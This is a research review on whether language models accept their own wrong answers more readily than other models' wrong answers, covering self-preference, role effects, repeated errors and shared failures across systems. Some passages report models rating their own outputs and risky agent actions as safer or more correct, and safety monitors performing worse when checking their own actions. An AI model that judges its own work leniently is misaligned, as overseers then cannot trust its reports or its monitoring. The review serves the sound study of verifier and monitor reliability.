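# Whether language models miss their own errors more than other models' errors

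## Verifiers, candidate answers and who wrote them

Self-verification means having a language model check an answer that the same model wrote. Developers use it widely. Coding agents review their own changes before finishing a task, safety pipelines ask a model to approve its output before a user sees it, and some training methods reward a model based on its own verdicts. These uses all depend on the model telling its wrong answers from its right ones. It may do this worse with its own answers than with answers from elsewhere, because whatever led it to make a mistake can also lead it to miss that mistake when checking. Researchers disagree about how large this difference is and what causes it.

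Self-verification, in which a model checks its own answer, can work. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using a school maths question. Razors come in packs of four at $4.00 a pack, the shop gives a second pack free with the first, and Heather has a $2.00 coupon. How many cents does each razor cost her if she takes two packs? She pays for one pack, less the coupon, so she gets eight razors for $2.00, or 25 cents each. PaLM-2-L, a Google model, answered 75 cents. It charged her for both packs, took off the coupon and divided $6.00 by eight. When given this candidate answer to check, PaLM-2-L took the free pack into account and judged the answer incorrect.

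The model that writes the answer is the generator, and the model that judges it is the verifier. Here they are the same model. To decide whether the verdict is right, researchers need a reference answer that the verifier never sees. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this procedure in *Verification Mirage* with questions about medical images. They freeze the generator's answer, ask the verifier in a new conversation whether it is correct, and then score the verdict against the reference answer.

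A verifier can make two kinds of error. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and the rejection rate on correct answers is the share of right answers it rejects. Both rates matter because a verifier that accepts everything never rejects a right answer, and if the generator is right 90% of the time, that verifier is 90% accurate without catching any errors. Jin and colleagues tested six small open-weight models, which accepted on average 71.0% of their own wrong answers. False acceptance was the more common failure in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

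Any such rate also depends on the candidate pool, the set of answers used to test the verifier. An on-policy pool holds answers that the verifier wrote. An off-policy pool holds answers from other models or from people, or correct answers into which someone has inserted errors. (The terms come from reinforcement learning, where a "policy" is a model's way of choosing what to do.) *RealCritic* (2025), a benchmark for critiques, makes much the same distinction between self-critique and cross-critique. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) divides pairs of generator and verifier into three types: self-verification, where the two are the same model; same-family verification, where they are related models from one series, such as two sizes of Llama 3; and cross-family verification, where they come from different series.

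### Recognising an error and avoiding it

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained each of their models at OpenAI to both write summaries and criticise them, so that the critic would have no knowledge that the writer lacked. They asked whether such a model should reliably find flaws in its own output. If it understands the flaws, they wrote, it "could have perhaps avoided them in the first place". But recognising errors can be easier than avoiding them, just as checking a solution can be easier than finding one.

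Checking an answer is most clearly easier than finding it when the two use different methods. Substituting a proposed solution back into an equation can check it in one step, even if the derivation took several. The razor question has no such shortcut. Anyone checking "75 cents" has to work out again how many packs Heather pays for, which is where the mistake happened. Jin and colleagues make the same point about medical images, where a verifier that has to find the same abnormality in the same picture is more or less answering the question again.

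*Broken by Default* (2026) describes an experiment in which models did security reviews of 89 programs they had written, all with security flaws that an automated prover had confirmed. The models identified 70 as vulnerable, so they had been able to recognise most of these flaws but had written them anyway. The figure somewhat overstates their ability, because every program was flawed and a reviewer that called every program vulnerable would have scored 89 out of 89. The prompt also named the kind of problem to look for, a hint the models did not have when they wrote the code.

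Luo and colleagues found that PaLM-2 models of every size did little better than guessing when they judged their own answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The larger models did better on grade-school maths. Luo and colleagues hypothesise that a model can often catch a calculation slip when it checks its answer, but misses a false belief because it still holds that belief. Their benchmark was also hard, because where possible they kept the wrong answer that a model gave most often.

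*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction without outside feedback, and to 89.0% after two. A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), found that self-correction did not generally work through prompting alone, but did work with reliable external feedback, with large-scale fine-tuning, or on a few unusually suitable tasks.

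Models now check their own work without being prompted. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, followed ten agents that work through a computer's command line and can run tests on what they build. After completing a first solution, the agents checked it 99.5% of the time. They detected 61% of the wrong solutions and repaired about half of the errors they detected. When an agent's checks found no problem, the solution was correct only 52% of the time. But each agent checked only its own solutions, so the study doesn't show whether it would have caught more errors in another agent's.

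### Three effects that look alike

Suppose a verifier accepts 60% of its own wrong answers and 40% of other models' wrong answers. The difference, 20 percentage points, is its own-error excess. This excess can have at least three different causes, so it does not by itself show favouritism.

Self-preference means favouring one's own output because it is one's own, or reads like it, whether or not it is correct. Some apparent self-preference is justified, since a strong model will often be right to prefer its own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) therefore counts self-preference as harmful only when the judge's own answer is wrong and the alternative is correct. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define self-preference more strictly, as how much more likely a judge is to favour its own inferior answer than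 to favour a similarly inferior answer from another model. Without that comparison, a judge that simply can't tell which answer to a hard question is better looks biased.

The role effect comes from whose turn the text appears in. A chat model receives a conversation divided into turns, some marked as the user's and some as its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives a simple example. After the question of what 1 + 1 is, a model leaves "the answer is 3" uncorrected when the words appear in its own turn, but corrects them when they appear in the user's message. The model can do the sum, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain why it leaves the error in its own turn.

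A third possibility is that a model misses the kinds of errors it makes itself. As a hypothetical example, PaLM-2-L might overlook the free pack whenever it works through the razor question, although it caught this mistake in the published example. It would then accept 75 cents regardless of who wrote the answer, how it was worded or whose turn it appeared in. Showing the model the same wrong answer in several ways distinguishes the three possibilities.

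| What changes | What stays the same | What a difference in acceptance would show |
|---|---|---|
| The 75-cent answer carries the label "your own answer" or "another model's answer" | The text, the mistake and the turn | Self-preference from stated authorship |
| The verifier or another model writes out the 75-cent answer, without a label | The mistake and the turn | Self-preference from familiar wording |
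| The 75-cent answer stands in the verifier's own turn or in the user's | The text and the mistake | The role effect |
| The answer is 75 cents (free pack forgotten) or 50 cents (coupon forgotten), both in a third party's wording | The author, the style and the turn | Failure to see errors of one's own kind |

The last comparison needs a second verifier, because 75 cents may be the more convincing mistake, one that any model would accept. Plausibility alone cannot explain the results if a verifier that tends to forget the coupon accepts 50 cents and rejects 75, while one that tends to forget the free pack does the reverse.

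*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed differences in wording by having ten models each pick 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored their own and one another's picks on a seven-point scale. Without labels, and after adjusting for the quality of the picks and the strictness of the judges, the preference for one's own picks disappeared once the researchers excluded two judges that barely distinguished between picks, giving at least 81% of their ratings on just two neighbouring scores. When labels were added, picks labelled "your own selection" scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher than picks labelled "another language model", depending on the criterion, regardless of which model had made them.

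*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) varied both the true author and the conversational turn in which the work appeared, mostly using computer code and risky actions by software agents. Simply stating who the author was had very little effect. Putting the action in the model's own turn made the model rate it as safer or more correct, especially when the model really had produced it. The weak effect of labels here differs from the result for story ingredients, where a label easily changed the score. This may be because story ingredients have no right answer, but nobody has run both tests on the same material.

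An ordinary comparison of on-policy and off-policy pools changes several factors in the table at once: the author, the mistakes and, if the test continues the original conversation, the turn in which the answer appears. Jin and colleagues hid the author's identity and gave every verifier the same wrong answers from all six models in a fresh context, which rules out labels and the role effect. This doesn't separate the effect of familiar wording from that of shared mistakes, so they also looked at correct answers. Self-preference should make a model accept more of its own answers, right or wrong, whereas blindness to a certain kind of mistake can affect only the wrong ones.

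Inserting errors on purpose also has a drawback. Tsui did this because, when a model misses a mistake that arose naturally, we can't tell whether it lacked the knowledge to see the mistake or had the knowledge and failed to use it. Inserted errors remove that ambiguity, but they are not the errors the model would have made, so they provide little evidence about the bottom row of the table.

### Why the pool decides what a judging score means

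Researchers often compare how well a model answers questions with how well it judges answers. This comparison is hard to interpret without knowing whose answers the model judged.

Suppose a verifier checks answers by solving each question again and comparing results, and it always gets the same result as before. It answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. When it checks its own answers, it accepts all of them, including the 20 wrong ones, so its false acceptance rate is 100%. It then checks a weaker model that gets 50 answers wrong, 35 of them on questions the verifier can solve. It rejects those 35 and accepts at most the other 15, so its false acceptance rate is at most 30%. Its own-error excess is therefore at least 70 percentage points, even though it uses the same method in both tests and has no bias toward its own text. A developer who used the second rate to predict how well the verifier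 checks its own answers would greatly overestimate its performance.

The off-policy score helps show whether a model can grade work by people or other models, and the on-policy score helps show whether it can filter its own. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) tested off-policy judging by showing models the options of multiple-choice questions one at a time and asking whether each was the right answer. The models judged the options about as accurately as they answered the questions without options, so judging was hardly easier than solving. Because the benchmark supplied the options, the result doesn't show how the same models would judge answers they had written themselves.

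An on-policy pool also changes with the model. A better model makes fewer mistakes, and the ones left may be harder to notice. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, though the models' skill at criticism grew even faster. Two models' scores at checking themselves therefore come from different tests. A fixed off-policy pool avoids this problem, but Khullar and colleagues worry that developers commonly test safety monitors on fixed examples and then have each monitor check its own actions, where it can perform worse than the test suggested. Lu and colleagues instead score a particular pairing of generator and verifier. Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's own accuracy.

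Researchers have four main views of why models accept their own errors and what might help. The first is that a model misses its own errors because it would make them again, so checking repeats the same flawed reasoning. The second is that models miss more of their own errors because these are often plausible answers to hard questions, which would mislead any verifier of similar ability, whoever wrote them. The third is that the cause is the answer's place in the conversation, so a model should catch many of the same errors when they appear in the user's turn. The fourth is that using a different model as the verifier would not help much, because different models make too many of the same errors.

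## The view that a model misses its own errors because it would repeat them

A language model asked for the lightest widely used structural metal may answer aluminium, but the correct answer is magnesium. Suppose the same model then has to check "aluminium". It has no quick test, so it works out its own answer and compares the two. Whatever produced "aluminium" the first time produces it again, so the answers match and the model accepts the error. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They found the same mistake in blogs and informal articles, where models may have picked it up.

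On this view, the verifier solves the question again, repeats the original mistake, and then correctly finds that the two answers match.

The view also predicts how large the own-error excess should be. Let r be the chance that a model, solving again a question it got wrong, reaches the same wrong answer. Let s be the chance that it reaches another model's wrong answer on a question that model got wrong. A verifier that only solves the question again and compares answers will accept a share r of its own errors and a share s of the other model's, so its own-error excess is r − s. For the view to explain the excess, r has to be high and s clearly lower, though most of the evidence concerns r.

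### Why a fresh start doesn't help, and when another route does

A fresh context removes the model's earlier working, and hiding the candidate answer prevents a plausible suggestion from influencing it. Neither changes the model itself, so if the mistake comes from something it learned in training, it will probably make the same mistake again.

A model can avoid repeating a mistake by checking its answer with a different method. Suppose it solves 3x + 5 = 20 by adding 5 to the right-hand side instead of subtracting it, which gives 3x = 25 and x = 25/3. It may make the same mistake if it solves the equation again. Substituting 25/3 into the original equation doesn't involve that step, and it shows that the left-hand side equals 30 instead of 20.

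But a new route helps only if it differs at the point where the error lies. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, fine-tuned a small model to read "at most n" as "fewer than n". The model then wrote programming tasks, each with a one-sentence specification and a program to carry it out. Running the programs produced the answer key. Although a computer did the calculation, the model had already written the misreading into the programs, and the key contained it on all 431 tasks that the researchers could check in the first round of one run. After three rounds of training on such keys, the model gave the right answer in at most 3% of test samples. When the original model, without the planted misreading, wrote the programs for the key, the figure was 23% to 58% across four runs.

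Chauhan and colleagues point out that the failure was nearly guaranteed, because they had trained the model to write the misreading into its programs. The success is a best case, because they knew that the original model didn't make the error. A second part of their study, on the original model's own mistakes about the programming language Python, is more informative. For example, the model often gave 55 as Python's result for rounding 54.5, when the correct result is 54. Training on the results of running code cut two such mistakes from 61% and 41% of samples to between 4% and 19%. Running the code could correct these mistakes because the results came from Python itself rather than from the model, but it couldn't correct a misreading of the English specification.

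The same thing can happen without any planted error. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite catalogue whose maintainers computed published figures in two ways, using different programming languages and data structures. The two methods agreed on seven counts, but three were wrong, including one that was more than four times too high. Both methods imported the same list of definitions, which gave the wrong meanings for status codes in the source catalogue.

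Writing tests for computer code is a less artificial way to see how much hiding the candidate helps. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs written by five language models and had models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, and tests written before any code caught 25%. Seeing the faulty code made the tests worse, but even tests written without it missed three quarters of the faults. These misses don't prove that the models repeated their mistakes in the tests, because the researchers had deliberately kept faults that were hard to expose, and a test can miss such a fault by never trying the right input.

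*Coding Triangle* (2025) partly separates these two explanations. When a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs of its tests, its programs scored up to 40% higher than on the benchmark's own tests. When the model generated random inputs and a correct solution supplied the outputs, the difference was at most 5%. Wrong expected outputs probably explain much of the larger gap, although the models' own inputs also tended to leave out unusual cases. The self-written tests still caught some errors.

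Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BiVerify*, tried the substitution idea on 170 competition maths problems. Their backward check starts from the answer and tests it against the conditions in the problem, while their forward check follows the solution step by step. The same model runs both checks, using software for exact algebra and arithmetic, and revises the solution when a check fails. Averaged over seven model settings, accuracy began at 45.6% and rose to 54.4% with backward checks alone, 61.4% with forward checks alone, and 65.7% with both.

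The backward check gained less than the forward check, even though it departs further from the original working. Almost all of the difference comes from one of the seven settings, GPT-5.4 mini with extended reasoning switched off, where backward checks reached 29.4% and forward checks 70.6%. In the other six, each direction was ahead about equally often. The forward check isn't a pure repeat either, since the software takes over calculations that the model might get wrong twice. Backward checks can also miss incomplete answers. If a problem asks for every solution of x² = 9 and the model answers 3, substitution will confirm the 3 without showing that −3 is missing. Zou and colleagues measured accuracy after revision, not how many wrong answers each check accepted.

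### Re-solving questions about medical images

Jin and colleagues came closest to measuring r directly. They took 1,503 wrong answers to questions about medical images and gave each question and image back to the model that had answered it, without showing the model its earlier answer. Of the new answers, 125 (8.3%) were correct, 1,138 (75.7%) repeated the original error or were compatible with it, and 240 (16.0%) were wrong in some other way or unclear.

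Re-solving corrected only 13.9% of errors on questions with two possible answers, such as yes-or-no questions. A model that changes a wrong answer on such a question must switch to the right one, so answering at random would correct half the errors.

Jin and colleagues also tested verification by re-solving, in which the model solves the problem again without seeing the candidate answer, then accepts the candidate if it matches the new answer. This method accepted 83% to 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, compared with 68% to 76% when the researchers showed the model the candidate and asked whether it was correct. Ordinary verification in these models is therefore not just re-solving, because re-solving alone would have accepted more of their own errors.

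Another of their experiments does not fit this view well. They took 255 cases in which the model Phi-4-Multimodal had accepted one answer but produced a different one when it solved the question again, and asked it to judge the second answer. It accepted both answers in 73.3% of cases. In 68 cases the two answers were a plain yes and a plain no, and it accepted both in 63 of these. A verifier that solved the question and compared answers could accept only one, so the model seems to have agreed with whatever it was shown. The sample is unusual because it contains only questions on which the model had already changed its answer, and it covers a single model. But the result shows that high false acceptance can arise without a repeated error.

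Models may also repeat some errors because of the temperature setting, which controls how much randomness goes into their choice of words. At temperature zero, a model gives nearly the same output every time it receives the same input, whether it is almost certain of the answer or only slightly favours it. In one comparison, Jin and colleagues had models re-solve each question nine times at temperature zero and accept the candidate answer if enough of the new answers agreed with it. This method accepted 99.6% of wrong answers, but that rate is little evidence of how confident the models were in them.

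### A better check by the same model

If a model had no way to detect its own errors, only a different verifier could help. Jin and colleagues' proposed remedy, MirageCheck, uses the same model throughout, without extra training or access to the reference answer. It rechecks only the answers that the model has already accepted.

In the first stage, Contrast, the model answers the question again without seeing the candidate, which gives a rival answer. It then sees both answers, but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would tell them apart. If the candidate places a shadow in the left lung and the rival places it in the right, the question might be which side the shadow is on. In the second stage, Measure, the model sees the image and this question in a fresh context, without either answer, and records what it observes. In the third stage, Bind, it receives the written observation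 and the two answers in random order, and picks the answer that the observation supports. The candidate remains accepted only if the model picks it.

False acceptance fell from about 73% to 40% in one of the paper's two sets of averages and from 71% to 45% in the other. The paper's headline claim is that the rate was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the strongest competing method, in which the model describes the image before it sees the candidate.

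A verifier can always accept fewer wrong answers by rejecting more of everything, so Jin and colleagues also report balanced accuracy. This is the average of two shares, the right answers accepted and the wrong answers rejected. A verifier that accepts everything scores 50%, and so does one that rejects everything. Across all models and datasets, MirageCheck raised balanced accuracy from about 55% to 60% or 61%. On one of the five datasets, PMC-VQA, the researchers compared it with simpler ways of withdrawing acceptances:

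| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary verification | 72.5% | 14.8% | 56.4% |
| Withdrawing acceptances at random | 66.3% | 23.1% | 55.3% |
| Withdrawing acceptances when re-solving disagrees | 64.9% | 18.7% | 58.2% |
| MirageCheck | 40.3% | 31.4% | 64.2% |

MirageCheck did much better than re-solving alone, but it rejected twice as many right answers as ordinary verification did. It also needs many requests to the model, about nine per answer where the researchers logged every call.

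It isn't clear where all of MirageCheck's improvement comes from. The method builds its question from a disagreement between the candidate and the rival, but re-solving usually produces no disagreement. On PMC-VQA, withdrawing acceptance when re-solving gave a different answer removed about a tenth of the false acceptances, while MirageCheck removed more than four tenths. The description of the method doesn't explain what happens when the rival repeats the candidate, which should be the usual case.

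Even so, the same model accepted an answer when asked to judge it but no longer accepted it when asked a smaller question about the image, so it could extract at least some of the evidence against its own error. The model seems to repeat its error partly because of how it tackles the whole question, and not only because of limits on what it can see. Jin and colleagues found that all six verifiers accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models', but they didn't repeat that comparison with MirageCheck, so we can't tell from their results whether it narrows that gap.

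Noticing errors also did little to help models fix them. In one experiment, models revised their answers over five rounds, using their own verdicts as feedback. With ordinary verification, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck, it finished almost unchanged at 41.3%, even though the share of initially wrong answers that the model accepted at some point fell from 87.7% to 42.7%. This is roughly what one would expect if models seldom find the right answer on a second attempt.

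These models also had trouble using evidence they were given. In a small test with 40 images, Jin and colleagues asked five verifiers whether a marked region lay, for instance, in the left or right half of the picture, and gave them the coordinate needed to answer. Of the readable verdicts, 60.4% were correct, compared with 54.8% without the coordinate. Repeating an earlier mistake can hardly explain a failure to compare a number with the image's midpoint. All six models in the study have at most about eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and medical images are hard for them. Much of their false acceptance may reflect general weakness, which stronger models would not share.

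### Errors that come back every time

Re-solving a question once can't show whether a model reliably makes a mistake or happened to make it twice, so researchers have to sample the same question many times. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports an unstable error, in which DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts at the same question. The model was guessing, and a second attempt would expose the guess. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) distinguishes errors of this kind, which tend to change with the wording of the prompt, from persistent errors, which return whatever the prompt. The re-solving view applies only to persistent errors, because it requires the model to make the same mistake again.

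To identify self-consistent errors, Tan and colleagues first take the model's most likely answer, at temperature zero. If that answer is wrong, they draw 15 more at a temperature of 0.5, which lets the answers vary. They call the error self-consistent if all 15 mean the same as the first, and inconsistent if even one differs. This test is strict, and it addresses the worry about temperature zero.

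On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters made 2,303 self-consistent errors and 31,076 inconsistent ones. The 72-billion-parameter model made 4,824 self-consistent errors and 11,796 inconsistent ones. In the Llama series, self-consistent errors rose from 1,124 at 1 billion parameters to 3,819 at 70 billion, while inconsistent errors fell from 23,560 to 8,165. Self-consistent errors therefore grew from 7% to 29% of all errors in the Qwen series, and from 5% to 32% in the Llama series.

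Tan and colleagues conclude that self-consistent errors stay stable or increase with model size. This holds between the smallest and largest models, but in both series the number of these errors peaked at a middle size. It then fell by 26% between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen models, and by 21% between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Inconsistent errors fell by more than half over the same ranges. Beyond the middle sizes, larger models do seem to make fewer self-consistent errors, but these decline much more slowly than inconsistent ones.

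Extended reasoning has a similar effect. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) sampled eight answers to each question from two Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing the model. Althoubi then measured the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question would be identical. On a standard set of maths problems, switching reasoning on raised this chance from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger. It rose in all ten comparisons, which also covered science and general knowledge, and in all nine comparisons limited to questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes.

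With reasoning, the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct also fell from 37% to 14%. So a reasoning model has fewer errors to catch, but when it does err, a second wrong attempt is more likely to match the first.

Tan and colleagues tested how well several methods detect self-consistent errors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and a set of science questions. They scored each method by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate right answers as more likely to be wrong than wrong ones.

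| Detection method | AUROC on inconsistent errors | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gave to the words of its answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Agreement in meaning across ten samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier on the model's internal activity, tested on the dataset it was trained on | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
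| The same kind of classifier, tested on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The ranges cover all four models and both datasets. Every method did worse on self-consistent errors. The agreement method's sharp drop is the least surprising result, because the researchers selected these errors for being consistent across samples. Right answers sometimes vary between samples, while self-consistent errors by definition hardly do, so the method can rate an error as more likely to be correct than a right answer.

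Agreement is still useful when both kinds of error are present. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a small Apple model that runs on users' devices and found that agreement across five samples was the only signal that worked on both trivia and maths. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99% and separated right from wrong answers barely better than chance.

The second row of the table matters most here because it tests self-verification, by asking a model whether its own answer is true. Scores dropped by 0.09 to 0.15 on self-consistent errors, as the view predicts, but stayed above 0.5 in all eight cases. A verifier that only solved the question again and compared answers would almost always repeat the error, so it couldn't do better than chance on these errors. The models must have used some other information that the answer was doubtful. The classifiers support this,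 because they did considerably better than chance using only the model's internal activity. So even when a model gives the same wrong answer 16 times, it can retain some information that the answer is wrong, and a simple true-or-false question recovers part of it.

Everything above concerns r. Tan and colleagues gave one figure for s in an early version of their paper. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The published version instead compares Qwen2.5-7B with five other models, and the overlap ranged from 5.4% to 28.7%. The highest overlap was with Qwen2.5-14B, a close relative, on science questions.

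These figures suggest that most stable errors are specific to one model, which is why Tan and colleagues added a classifier that reads a second model's internal activity. But the figures don't mean that Llama would catch the other 90.4% of Qwen's errors. On those questions Llama may have given the right answer, a different wrong answer, or the same wrong answer in only some samples. The comparison also didn't test whether Llama would reject the wrong answer when shown it, and a model that would never produce "aluminium" itself might still accept it when someone suggests it. The questions were short factual ones, where an error is often a single mistaken association. There are many more ways to go wrong in a long proof or a large program, and the overlap there could be quite different.

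## The view that hard questions and plausible mistakes explain the gap

Most of a model's wrong answers are to questions it finds hard, and many of a capable model's wrong answers look right. On this view, that is enough to explain the gap, and another verifier of similar ability would accept the same answers. The model seems to miss more of its own errors because researchers compare them with errors that are easier to reject, such as a weaker model's mistakes or errors inserted on purpose.

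This view attributes a missed error to the difficulty of the question and the plausibility of the wrong answer, so it makes no difference which model wrote the answer. On the re-solving view, the model that wrote "aluminium" accepts it because that model would write it again.

This view attributes the gap to both hard questions and plausible mistakes, but either explanation could be true without the other. An easy question can have a tempting wrong answer, and a model can answer a hard question with obvious nonsense. The evidence that plausible mistakes explain the gap is much stronger than the evidence that hard questions do.

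### Why separate systems fail on the same questions

Software engineers ran into this problem decades before language models. For critical systems such as flight control, some proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and using the majority result. They hoped the versions would fail independently, so that if each failed once in a thousand runs, any given pair would fail together only once in a million.

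Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope is usually mistaken, even if the teams never speak to each other. They imagined a large population of programmers and gave each input a number, the share of the population whose programs would fail on it. This number, d, is in effect the input's difficulty. If two programs come from the population at random, both fail on that input with probability d². Over all inputs, the chance that both fail is the average of d², which can be split into two parts:

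average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d

The variance measures how much difficulty varies across inputs. If failures were independent, only the first part would remain. So programs fail independently, on average, only if every input is equally difficult.

The same holds for models answering questions. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of failing on each question in half of a set and a 55% chance on each question in the other half, so it fails on 30% overall. Two models that fail independently on each question would both fail on 0.25% of the easy questions (0.05²) and 30.25% of the hard ones (0.55²), which averages 15.25%. If every question had a 30% failure chance, they would both fail on only 9%. Differences in difficulty therefore increase shared failures even if the models have no training data or habits in common.

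The second system fails on 51% of the questions that the first system got wrong, compared with 30% of the whole set. Eleven in twelve of those questions are hard. Someone who looked only at them might conclude that the two systems had the same blind spot.

Adding a third system and taking a majority vote barely helps. The vote is wrong on 29.1% of questions, because on the hard half the majority is wrong slightly more often than a single system. If all the questions were equally hard, the vote would be wrong on 21.6%.

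Low failure rates don't remove the problem either. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs, and about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five programs would fail less than once in a billion runs. Because some inputs in the example are harder than others, it takes seventeen programs to reach that rate.

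Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption on 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from the same specification. The specification described an imaginary anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, ran each program on a million random test cases, and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. If failures were independent, we would expect about 126 cases in which two or more programs failed together at these failure rates. There were 1,255 such cases, and in two of them eight programs failed.

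About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, the programs had to work out whether three points lay on a straight line. More than one programmer checked whether the angle at one of the points was zero, and forgot that the points also lie on a line when the angle is 180 degrees.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others. When they asked the students which parts had caused the most trouble, the replies were surprisingly similar. They also suggest that compilers and testing may catch unusual mistakes and leave common ones. If training similarly removes a language model's unusual errors, those that remain in a capable model would be the ones that other models also accept as correct.

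### From shared failures to an own-error excess

Shared failures alone don't make a language model miss its own errors more often than another model's. In Eckhardt and Lee's statistical model, all systems find the same questions hard, so two equally able systems make their errors on the same mix of questions. A verifier should then detect both sets of errors equally well. For a gap to appear, the other system's errors have to fall on easier questions than the verifier's own.

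Suppose that a verifier accepts 70% of wrong answers to the hard questions above and 20% of wrong answers to the easy ones, whoever wrote them. Eleven-twelfths of its own errors are on hard questions, so it accepts 65.8% of its own errors. A weaker generator fails on 80% of the hard questions and 40% of the easy ones, so two-thirds of its errors are on hard questions and the verifier accepts 53.3% of its errors. The own-error excess is 12.5 percentage points, even though authorship has no effect on the verifier's decisions.

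Unlike the re-solving view, this view therefore predicts that the excess will disappear when the other generator is as capable as the verifier, and become negative when the other generator is more capable. The excess should also disappear when researchers match the answers for quality, as Roytburg and colleagues do in their definition of self-preference.

This explanation leaves out errors that are peculiar to one model. If only difficulty mattered, a model answering a question again would be no more likely to repeat its error than another equally able model would be to make it, so r and s from the previous section would be equal. Tan and colleagues found that models share few of their stable errors, which suggests that r and s differ, at least for short factual questions.

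Eckhardt and Lee also count a shared failure when two programs give different wrong outputs. But a verifier that solves a question and gets a different wrong answer would correctly reject the candidate, though on the basis of its own error. So a question's difficulty isn't enough to make a verifier accept a wrong answer. The answer also has to be plausible.

### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

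In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied the difficulty of the question and the strength of the model that wrote the answer separately. They had 15 models answer more than 4,000 questions in maths, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and judge answers to them. When judging, each model wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. To measure a question's difficulty, the researchers gave each model 64 attempts at it and averaged the success rates of all 15.

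*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey that draws on this study, reports that verifiers rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of questions and 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter. Zhou and colleagues found no clear trend in how often verifiers accepted wrong answers as questions got harder. This counts against the claim about hard questions and means the 70% and 20% in the example above are not typical of these models.

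Zhou and colleagues noticed that verifiers tend to work out their own answer and compare it with the candidate. On hard questions their own answer is often wrong, so they reject right answers that don't match it. In the hard group, 39.1% of wrongful rejections contained this kind of mistake. This may also explain why difficulty has so little effect on how often verifiers reject wrong answers. A verifier whose own answer is wrong will usually still disagree with a wrong candidate, unless it has made the same mistake.

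Generator strength had the opposite effect. It made little difference to how often verifiers accepted right answers, but verifiers caught far fewer of the wrong answers that stronger generators wrote. This held in all three subject areas and for nearly all the verifiers. Zhou and colleagues compared the generators only on questions that every generator had got wrong at least once, so the difference had to come mainly from the answers, not from stronger generators making their errors on harder questions.

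This is probably because weaker models make more errors that show on the surface, such as bad arithmetic or steps that contradict each other. On the razor question, for example, a weak model might write that Heather pays for one pack and then, two lines later, subtract her coupon from the price of two. A verifier can reject this without knowing how the offer works. PaLM-2-L's answer of 75 cents has no such contradiction, so a verifier has to go back to the question to find the mistake. Zhou and colleagues used another language model to look for surface errors in wrong answers, and found that these errors became rarer as the generators got stronger. Saunders and colleagues' finding that larger models write summaries that are harder to criticise fits this pattern.

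A better verifier didn't help much with these errors. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers on maths. The two performed similarly on answers from strong generators, and filtering with either raised the share of correct answers by at most about 10 percentage points. Filtering helped weaker generators more. On one set of fairly easy maths problems, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 was 10.3 points less accurate than the 27-billion-parameter version. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference was 2.5 points.

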